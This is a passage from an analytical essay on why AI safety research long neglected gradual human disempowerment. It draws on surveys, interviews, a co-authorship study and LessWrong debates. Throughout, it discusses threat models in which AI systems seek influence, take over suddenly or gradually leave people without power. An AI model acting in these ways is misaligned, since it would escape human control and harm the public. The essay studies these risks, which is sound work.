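Several researchers tried to bring the groups together before the public quarrel was at its worst. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake because the two sets of problems are connected.

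Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four questions: whether research is about present or much more advanced systems, whether the effects are immediate or lasting, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Slow structural failure fits neither label well. It could begin with systems that companies already sell, take decades, and end as badly as a sudden takeover. A researcher who accepted the usual division could easily have assumed that it was the other camp's subject.

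In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that the two camps could support the same policies for different reasons, an arrangement the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. The 2023 pause letter offered a chance to try this, since its supporters and the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers both wanted watermarks for synthetic media. The researchers acknowledged the agreement but thought the letter's hype outweighed it, so a shared policy wasn't enough to make the two sides cooperate.

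Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, made the most detailed attempt from within the rationalist community. He gave existing areas of AI research marks out of ten for how much they would help to prevent an existential catastrophe:

| Research area | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 |
| Interpretability | 8 |
| Computational social choice (using computers to study and make group decisions) | 7 |
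| Fairness in machine learning | 6 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 |
| Preference learning (teaching a system what people want) | 1 |

So two of the main subjects of AI ethics did much better than preference learning, which many people regard as central to alignment. Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for what governments would demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years. A government can't easily require companies to make their systems accountable until somebody has worked out how. He also ordered the areas from least to most socially complex, and put accountability last because it involves many people and many AI systems.

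The Alignment Forum curated the post, and it appears among the best LessWrong posts of 2020. One reader ranked fairness, accountability and interpretability lower, arguing that people who want to reduce existential risk don't need to wait for better techniques in these areas because simpler solutions already exist. The reader disagreed about what would work but showed no sign of contempt for the people who study fairness.

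The post is good evidence that rationalists would listen to a case for the value of fairness and accountability research, at least when a respected member made it. But Critch was recommending technical areas of computer science, so the post doesn't show that readers would have been equally open to a sociologist's account of who owns AI companies. The later *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* goes somewhat further by treating earlier work on how algorithms affect society as a foundation for safety research.

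### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller made the most detailed measurement of the separation by studying the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing. The others are the two main ethics conferences and SaTML, a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

Roytburg and Miller narrowed 102,329 papers to 11,831 by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords wrongly matched 41% of unrelated papers for safety and 56% for ethics. They therefore used a language model to classify whether each paper was about either field, based on its title and abstract, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of the model's classifications and agreed with more than 90% of them.

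Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed otherwise. They labelled each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers in the sample.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% | 6,442 |
| All authors | 46.5% | 35.1% | 18.3% | 20,690 |
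| Authors with two or more papers | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% | 4,564 |

They then built a network from the authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Their main result is that homophily, the share of links joining authors in the same camp, was 83.1%. If authors had chosen co-authors without regard to camp, it would have been about 50%.

This seems inconsistent with the last row of the table, in which most authors are mixed. Under these definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. A joint safety paper would make the ethics author mixed, a joint ethics paper would make the safety author mixed, and a paper with both kinds of keyword would make both mixed. Yet almost 17% of the links in the result cross between camps.

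Roytburg and Miller therefore appear to have assigned each mixed author to one camp, by a rule they don't give. This fits the homophily they report, which is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. If there are only two camps, these figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between them, so 491 of every 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a camp.

The method creates part of the separation, because writing a paper together makes two researchers' records more alike and so makes the two more likely to be assigned to the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels, but this doesn't correct for the problem, because shuffled labels no longer depend on what people wrote together. The real separation is probably still large, since fewer than one paper in ten is mixed.

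Roytburg and Miller also say in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps, but the figure was still 86.4% after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels. In most research networks, a few very well-connected people link most of the others, so this result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

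The distances between authors are also less dramatic than the abstract suggests. Among pairs with one author from each camp, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. So an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author.

The choice of sources matters even more for the cultural explanation. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because nobody had reviewed them and many would later appear at a conference. They also left out journals, company reports and forum posts. But many safety researchers who are close to the rationalist community don't publish at conferences. Transformer reports that when David Krueger asked such researchers why, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write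 machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is like three years elsewhere.

Many of the safety authors in the sample are therefore probably academics who study subjects such as robustness and may never have read LessWrong. A sample that included the forums might have shown a wider gap, but it might also have included more posts like Critch's, which bring the fields together without producing joint papers.

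Researchers can write separately without distrusting each other, since they usually write with colleagues who share a laboratory, a supervisor or a method. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction and scoping arguments explain the separation, but they didn't test this, and they acknowledge that co-authorship misses other kinds of intellectual exchange. They didn't use citations because they considered them too noisy a sign of influence. But citations would be more useful than co-authorship for finding out whether safety researchers used structural ideas from AI ethics, because a researcher can borrow a theory from someone they have never met.

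The safety keyword list includes "race to the bottom", "multipolar dynamics" and "loss of control", while the ethics list includes "power asymmetry", "economic displacement" and "labor rights". A paper on gradual disempowerment could easily use terms from both lists and count as mixed, the category with by far the fewest papers at these conferences.

### What the field counts as safety

A field's definition can also keep ideas out, even when nobody is hostile. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field affect what its researchers read, whom they work with and whom politicians treat as experts. Safety researchers often treat their field as the study of catastrophes caused by future systems, which makes bias, privacy, distortions of democracy and the private concentration of power seem marginal.

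A second habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this would exclude much of the field's work, including proposals to license large models and Bostrom's theoretical arguments. It would also exclude most political economy, regardless of how safety researchers felt about ethics scholars.

The focus on catastrophe should not have excluded slow structural failure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others that describes the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or a cause of "our permanent disempowerment". Someone who accepted that definition had reason to study how disempowerment might happen gradually. Safety researchers more likely neglected slow failure because of what they assumed would cause the harm. In the same passage, Dalrymple and his coauthors expect the danger to come especially from systems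 more intelligent than people.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broader field that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. But this definition leaves out some structural questions because, as they note, much work on power and legitimacy isn't about reducing harm. If a company's AI ran a city well and treated everyone kindly, a political philosopher could still ask what gave the company the right to govern. That question is close to what *Gradual Disempowerment* calls relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence.

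Before their comparison of ethics and safety abstracts, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued for a broader field in their review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They warned that equating AI safety with existential risk may put off researchers who have other motives, and may turn people who disagree about existential risk against safety measures in general. Looking mainly at peer-reviewed research, they found a great deal of safety work on practical problems, such as making current systems robust and interpretable. This suggests that the field is less narrow than its critics suppose. But robustness and interpretability are mostly technical subjects, so the field could still contain little work on markets and states.

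### Whether the mistrust kept structural ideas out

The mistrust was mutual. Ethics scholars published signed articles linking the safety side to eugenics, a more serious charge than the safety side's complaint of vagueness. People on the safety side more often dismissed their critics in passing or decided not to answer. Academics with no stake in the ethics dispute were also wary of AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared the feeling to the suspicion people have of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion", according to Transformer.

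The way critics presented their case probably made structural ideas easier to ignore. The statement on the pause letter objects to concentrated power, but it also claims that powerful AI is a fantasy. A safety researcher who was sure the second claim was wrong had little reason to expect much from the first. This was unfortunate, because the statement's point about profit applies at least as well to very capable AI as to the systems the critics had in mind.

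But some readers found the concern about concentrated power among the easiest parts of AI ethics to accept. In the EA Forum discussion of Gebru's Wired article, one commenter thought she was wrong to say that financial interests had co-opted effective altruism, but listed problems she had raised that deserved work, including unemployment caused by AI and the concentration of power in organisations that deploy AGI. The author who wanted an alliance with Gebru and Mitchell also chose concentrated power as the common ground.

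Structural ideas also met resistance outside the safety community. Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Metcalf, told Hendrix that she had written a paper arguing that fairness is the wrong test for automated decisions. She had presented an early version shortly before the pandemic. She thought the essential question was when it is acceptable to replace people's power to decide for themselves, which is close to the worry behind gradual disempowerment.

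After a conference rejected one of Burrell's papers, she asked around and found colleagues with unpublished papers about power in AI. According to Metcalf, many of the papers' earlier reviews had amounted to "don't name power", even at interdisciplinary computing conferences. The editors looked for papers that had struggled to find a publisher, so we can't tell from their experience how common this was, and reviewers may have had other, good reasons to reject the papers. But if the editors are right, some of the most relevant work in AI ethics was hard for anyone to find before 2024, regardless of what safety researchers thought of the field.

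Hostility to ethics scholars also came too late to have started the neglect of slow AI failure, though it could have prolonged that neglect for a few years. The AI ethics conferences started in 2018, and the fiercest exchanges came between 2022 and 2024. Safety researchers had been writing about advanced AI since the early 2000s and had produced little on slow failure by the time the quarrel began.

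Direct evidence that mistrust blocked ideas would be a case of a safety researcher rejecting a structural argument because an ethics scholar had made it. The closest example in these disputes is the commenter who objected to "wokeism" and didn't discuss the structural argument in Gebru's article, that whoever pays for research decides what it studies.

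## Other explanations for the neglect

Distrust of AI ethics came too late to have started the neglect of slow failure, and the politics norm mostly restricted campaigning and comment on the news. Several simpler explanations don't depend on either. Safety researchers may have thought a sudden takeover much more likely. They may have followed the effective altruist habit of looking for problems that few people work on and that extra effort can solve. If most of them had studied mathematics or computing, they may have chosen problems that suited their training. Donors may have paid for other work, or there may have been no research programme on slow failure for a newcomer to join. Any of these would produce the same shortage of papers, but they predict different things about what researchers believed, who did the existing structural work, and how people reacted when someone asked for more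 of it.

### What researchers expected

Fear of a takeover is much older than the rationalist community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people as the machines became more efficient. If belief in a sudden takeover explains the neglect, we would expect researchers to have rated slow scenarios unlikely, and those who came to doubt a sudden takeover to have started working on something else.

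In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers, most of them at leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

- A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
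- Several systems learn to seek influence during training and fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence.
- AI contributes to a war between people that would not otherwise have been catastrophic.
- Somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The scenarios about influence-seeking systems and measurable goals are the two from Christiano's 2019 post. Only the one about measurable goals is a slow structural failure. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios".

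The survey question was about the causes of a catastrophe, not its overall likelihood, so it separates two beliefs that people often confuse. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance, and attributes 15% of that to measurable goals, puts the slow scenario at 1.5%. Someone with the same split who thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance puts it at 7.5%. They disagree about how worried to be, but they agree about how likely slow failure is relative to takeover.

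By their median estimates, researchers thought the two sudden AI scenarios together were roughly twice as likely as the slow one. That could justify spending twice as much effort on them, but not leaving the slow scenario almost unstudied. Opinion had also been moving in the slow scenario's favour, as 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile system since their first year in the field. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett noted that the hostile-system scenario had still received far more scrutiny than the others, most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years.

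The medians don't show how much the respondents disagreed. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave it 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The respondents also weren't very confident, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is limited evidence here because the scenarios overlapped, almost half of the researchers didn't reply, and the sample included governance researchers, who may have taken slow failure more seriously than technical researchers did. The slow scenario was also about bad measures of what people want, not about states that stop needing their citizens.

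Some respondents described their "other scenarios" for how things could go wrong, most of which had never appeared in any public write-up. They may not have published these ideas because the ideas were political, or because they didn't have enough to say about them.

Interviews from a few years later show a similar gap between what people believed and what they worked on. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a report for the research organisation FAR AI. Seven accepted the takeover story to some degree and two rejected it. Alex Turner expected a complicated mixture of job losses, shifts in wealth and a gradual loss of human control. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that hardly needed people and eventually confined them to something like a wildlife reserve, perhaps Australia. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover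 at about 1%, and the chance of a world in which a few people permanently hold most of the wealth and power at about 5%.

Gillian Hadfield said that if banks and courts relied on AI systems that didn't follow social and legal rules, people might lose trust in those institutions and stop dealing with them, as in a bank run. She thought an economy might never recover, because nobody knows how to rebuild trust.

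McLean also asked which research would reduce the danger most. Six people chose mechanistic interpretability, although two others were against it. Four chose tests of how models behave, and four chose work that would help governments regulate AI, such as ways to detect when someone is training a large model. McLean reports nobody choosing research on wages, taxation or the state. Belrose came closest by recommending open-source AI to spread power more widely.

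McLean picked the experts partly for their variety of opinion, and all of them accepted some existential risk from AI. McLean didn't raise every topic in every interview, so the eight experts who neither accepted nor rejected the takeover story may have had a view that wasn't recorded. Nobody from MIRI was available, and its staff would probably have added to the support for the takeover story. Even so, both studies suggest that disbelief in slow failure explains the neglect in the 2000s better than the neglect after 2020.

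The expectation that AI would improve quickly may have contributed more to the neglect than disbelief in slow failure. Four of the experts thought AI would probably improve extremely fast once it could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Someone who expects the whole transition to take months can agree that institutions would slowly stop serving people, but think there won't be time for it. This belief didn't always keep people away from the subject. David Krueger told McLean that less than a month might pass between a fairly normal world and one in which superhuman systems were out of control, but within two years he had co-authored *Gradual Disempowerment*.

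### How newcomers learned what to work on

According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, Ahmed and colleagues argue that building the AI safety community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. Forums, career advice, forecasting and prizes could pass on a field's priorities even if nobody objected to politics. On a forum, newcomers learn which subjects get votes and replies from people they admire. Career advisers send them towards jobs that exist, and before 2025 hardly any organisation was hiring someone to study how automation would affect a government's tax base. Forecasters prefer questions that will have a clear answer by a certain date, such as when AI will pass a particular test, to questions like when citizens will have lost their influence. The sponsor of a prize has to describe the problem in advance and compare the entries, so prizes suit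 problems that are already well defined.

Funding helped the priorities spread. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the cryptocurrency company FTX, strengthened the community with large grants in 2022. The fund lasted less than a year, but the people and organisations it had supported carried on.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of research conduct, cites the study as evidence that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. Four of McLean's interviewees likewise thought that too many people deferred to a few leading figures, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano. Such deference could explain why a subject that the leaders ignored stayed small, but it doesn't explain why deference to Christiano failed to make slow failure a popular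 subject after 2019.

Ahmed and colleagues provide better evidence that the community selects for technical interests than that it selects against political ones. The typical recruit they describe is a computer science student. Ahmed had worked for the AI Now Institute, among other organisations, so she knew the political criticism of technology companies well. But she and her colleagues set out to explain how the community holds together rather than which people it loses.

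Two of McLean's interviewees thought that many of the field's "computer science and math kids" undervalued other disciplines. Hadfield's example was the assumption that everybody shares a set of "human values" that an AI could learn. Social scientists would say that norms arise from how people behave towards each other and change when that behaviour changes. A researcher who thinks of values as a fixed list has little reason to ask what happens to them when much of that behaviour comes from AI systems.

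Holly Elmore thought people in AI safety unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical, and had persuaded themselves that the work they found fun was the best way to save the world. If she was right, researchers would study conflict through game theory and leave out history and public finance. Christiano's examples of community work roughly fit that pattern.

Three people said the field had long underestimated public opinion and policy. Jamie Bernardi attributed this to a general mistrust of governments in rationalist circles, too little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. His explanation is cultural, but it differs from the norm of avoiding politics, because a person can think hard about governments and conclude that they are useless. That person would still be unlikely to spend years working out how to keep governments dependent on their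 citizens.

### The arithmetic of neglected problems

Effective altruists often choose causes by asking how large a problem is, how few people work on it and how much extra effort would help. Slow AI failure did badly on only one of these tests, or on two if economists and political scientists count as already working on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that takeover and slow failure each have a 5% chance of happening, and that 300 people work on takeover and 10 on slow failure. One more researcher lowers a risk by roughly its probability, times the share of it that doubling the present effort would remove, divided by the number of people already working on it. If doubling the effort on takeover would remove a tenth of the risk, one more person would lower it by 5% × 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 0.0017 percentage points.

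One more person working on slow failure does as much good as one more on takeover if doubling the effort on slow failure would remove only a third of one per cent of the risk, because 5% × 0.0033 ÷ 10 gives the same result. An effective altruist who accepted these numbers should have preferred slow failure unless it seemed about thirty times harder to make progress on. But if 3,000 economists, political scientists and officials are already working on it, doubling their effort would have to remove the entire risk for one more person to do as much good there as on takeover.

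A commenter on LessWrong made the second kind of argument after the disempowerment paper came out. The commenter thought that between 1% and 10% of the AI safety community should work on the subject. The community is tiny, and the commenter estimated that the world spends less than a thousandth as much on AI safety as on making AI more capable. The commenter argued that the rest of the world would have a chance to notice slow failure, so the community should work on dangers that nobody else will have time to address, above all an AI that suddenly turns on people.

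Even 1% to 10% may be more than the subject had been getting. The argument also assumes that people who notice the failure will still be able to act, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Korinek and Stiglitz had made a start on studying an economy that no longer needed workers, but very few outsiders were working on this before 2025. Safety researchers who left slow failure to economists were therefore probably leaving it to almost nobody.

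Donors' preferences are harder to separate from researchers' own. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that money and attention are "systematically out of sync", whereas research should have followed grants if funders had set the field's direction. Interpretability had received only about $1 million in grants, yet it attracted about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from that sum. In governance, funding came before publications. Salaries may account for some of the mismatch, since AI companies pay many interpretability researchers directly.

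The finding about governance is evidence against a simple version of the funding explanation, that researchers were willing to do the work but lacked money. But governance grants cover many subjects, and LintzA's complaint was that funders avoided research that was necessarily political. Newer funders may not change this much. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023, and that investors put about $268 million into safety startups. Governments might not want to fund studies of how governments lose interest in their citizens, and it is hard to see how a startup could make money from such research.

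### Fields with other customs

Mainstream machine learning had no norm against political argument, yet it did even less of this work. Christiano estimated that under 2% of NeurIPS papers were about scenarios with several AI systems, a far smaller share than he estimated for the rationalist and effective altruist communities. So a field can neglect the subject without a norm against political argument.

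However, most machine-learning researchers weren't trying to prevent a catastrophe of any kind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander recalls a survey from 2012–2014 in which technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 7%, compared with around 20% among people in more speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had encountered few of the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those least familiar with them were also the least worried. The comparison suggests that people with technical training don't turn to political economy on their own. It can't show what worried technical people would have done without the norm.

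AI ethics scholars, by contrast, welcomed arguments about power, but critics of the technology industry mostly left out the step in which institutions no longer need human labour or consent. Some scholars still prefer not to start from machines that could do nearly everything. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) ask researchers to pay less attention to the worst possible consequences of AI and more to the social structures in which people use it. That is good advice for studying a welfare office that buys software today, but it is less helpful for understanding what happens to that office when the state no longer taxes wages.

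*AI Development for the Public Interest* criticised AI safety from the sociotechnical side in 2021, but it also credited the field with radical systems thinking that looked much further ahead than usual, citing work on AI arms races as an example. A theory of gradual disempowerment needed that long view and an interest in institutions, and few people had both.

Some of those who did were in AI governance. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who both came from political science, argued that people usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, such as a faulty system or a malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk, in which AI changes the incentives around it in ways that make harm more likely, even if every system works and nobody intends it. For example, a new weapon can make two countries more willing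 to attack each other even though neither wanted a war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe belonged to the wider network around effective altruism, so its dislike of political argument didn't stop them from raising the idea. They had the right training, as the explanation from technical backgrounds predicts. But their article was mainly about competition and international security. They named the problem but did not work out how a state might come to need its citizens less. The disempowerment paper did so at length six years later.

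None of that paper's six authors gave an economics or political science department as their affiliation. Krueger and David Duvenaud are professors of machine learning, and Kulveit came from physics and had written on LessWrong for years. Deger Turan ran the forecasting platform Metaculus, and Nora Ammann worked at ARIA, a British agency that funds research. A technical education and long membership of the community evidently did not prevent people from writing about slow failure. But they may have delayed it, and the authors did ask social scientists for help.

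Progress in AI may explain why *Gradual Disempowerment*, Drago and Laine's essays and *Artificial Power* all appeared in 2025. They came from different communities with different attitudes to politics. Defending MIRI's early theoretical work to McLean, Evan Hubinger said that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. Something similar could be true of economics. In 2015 an economy without human workers was a thought experiment, but by 2025 companies were using language models for office work. LessWrong's managers had also stopped discouraging posts about American politics a few years earlier, so a weaker norm against discussing politics could also have contributed to *Gradual Disempowerment* and Drago and Laine's essays.

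### How LessWrong received the disempowerment paper

The authors posted a summary of their paper on LessWrong, and the long discussion that followed could show what readers objected to. If political content was the obstacle, we would expect somebody to have called the subject divisive or unsuitable for the site. If Critch was right that people disregard a problem until a solution seems plausible, we would expect readers to have asked for something more concrete.

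Some commenters asked for something more concrete. One agreed that society probably serves people partly because it needs their labour, and was glad that someone was studying this. But the commenter thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI systems that were misaligned in a more straightforward way. The commenter argued that shareholders would still own the companies and could replace any AI that worked against them, and that politicians could campaign against an economy that starved the voters. Unable to fill the gaps in the story, the commenter wanted a simple scenario, even a caricature, in which every step was plausible.

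One author answered that owners already understand little of what their companies do, and admitted having very little idea what their own shares were doing. A chief executive who sees competition forcing the company to behave badly can shut down a department, but that doesn't stop the other companies.

The longest argument was about alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whom McLean had also interviewed, doubted that slow failure could happen if each AI system reliably served the person it worked for and making it do so cost little. He argued that people would ask their AIs whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless, and refuse any that would. Shareholders and officials would protect their own power out of selfishness, without needing to cooperate. He was worried about small groups using AI to seize control, but he thought that was a different problem with different remedies.

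Several people disagreed with Greenblatt. One wrote that an organisation that waited hours for people to consider an AI's advice would lose to one that let the AI decide in seconds. Another thought an AI that serves a person's wishes won't make that person wise. For example, if half the officials in a government ask how to fix a bad rule and the other half ask how to follow it without embarrassment, the rule may well survive. Kulveit doubted that leaders have as much freedom as Greenblatt assumed, since even prime ministers often end up serving the institutions they head.

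Greenblatt's view is itself a rival explanation for the neglect, because anyone who held it had good reason to work on alignment and expect that work to eliminate slow failure. Christiano had made similar arguments against Critch in 2021, so the idea was familiar in the field well before the paper came out.

The discussion included some politics. One person cited the Trump administration's tariffs as an example of leaders ignoring good advice, and nobody complained. Another joked that LessWrong readers worry about concentrated power when thinking about democracy but forget about it when thinking about beating China. In the argument that followed, someone said they would rather not debate how the United States and China compared. Nobody came closer to avoiding a political question, and this person still went on arguing about whether an American victory would also concentrate power.

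Some readers seemed ready to dismiss the paper. Greenblatt's first comment was popular even though he said he hadn't read the paper in detail, and another reader found that sad. Greenblatt agreed and voted against his own comment. One of the authors defended him because he had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't address directly.

The thread fits Critch's point about solutions better than his point about politics. Kulveit and colleagues had written that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and the 2026 map of power-concentration research described people who accepted the problem but didn't know what to do about it. The thread also suggests that the AI companies had thought little about the subject. One participant had spent two years asking people there, including founders, what a good future after advanced AI would look like, and almost none had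 an answer beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race.

But the people in this discussion chose to take part, and readers who found the subject distastefully political could have closed the page. The paper was also abstract, and it appeared after LessWrong had become more tolerant of politics. A similar paper in 2012 might have drawn a different response.

### How the explanations combine

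These explanations influence one another. A donor who expects a sudden takeover pays for technical research, which creates jobs for mathematicians. The mathematicians then find slow failure vague because nobody has put it in a form they can work with. A custom against politics would make each step more likely by giving people another reason to prefer the technical problem. Adding up the separate effects would therefore count some influences twice.

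| Explanation | Prediction | Observation | What reinforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover seemed more likely | Researchers rate slow failure as improbable | In 2020 the median for the slow scenario was about the same as for each of the other four | Forecasts about when AI will reach human level |
| AI would advance too fast | People accept the mechanism but expect no time for it | Four of 17 experts expected very fast progress; Krueger thought it plausible and still worked on slow failure | Belief in takeover |
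| Other people would deal with it | Safety researchers leave it to economists and political scientists | One LessWrong commenter argued this; few outsiders were working on it | Little contact with other disciplines |
| Technical training | Machine learning neglects it too, and political scientists take it up | Both happened, but at least three of the disempowerment paper's six authors had technical backgrounds | Career advice, prizes and the politics norm |
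| Funders' priorities | Research follows grants | Grants and research were out of step, though LintzA saw little money for political research | Donors' belief in takeover and wish to look non-partisan |
| No research programme | People accept the problem but ask what they could do | Readers of the paper wanted concrete scenarios, and its authors had no plan | Technical training |
| Alignment would solve it | People argue about whether aligned AI keeps its users in control | This was the longest argument on LessWrong | The early focus on one AI and one set of operators |
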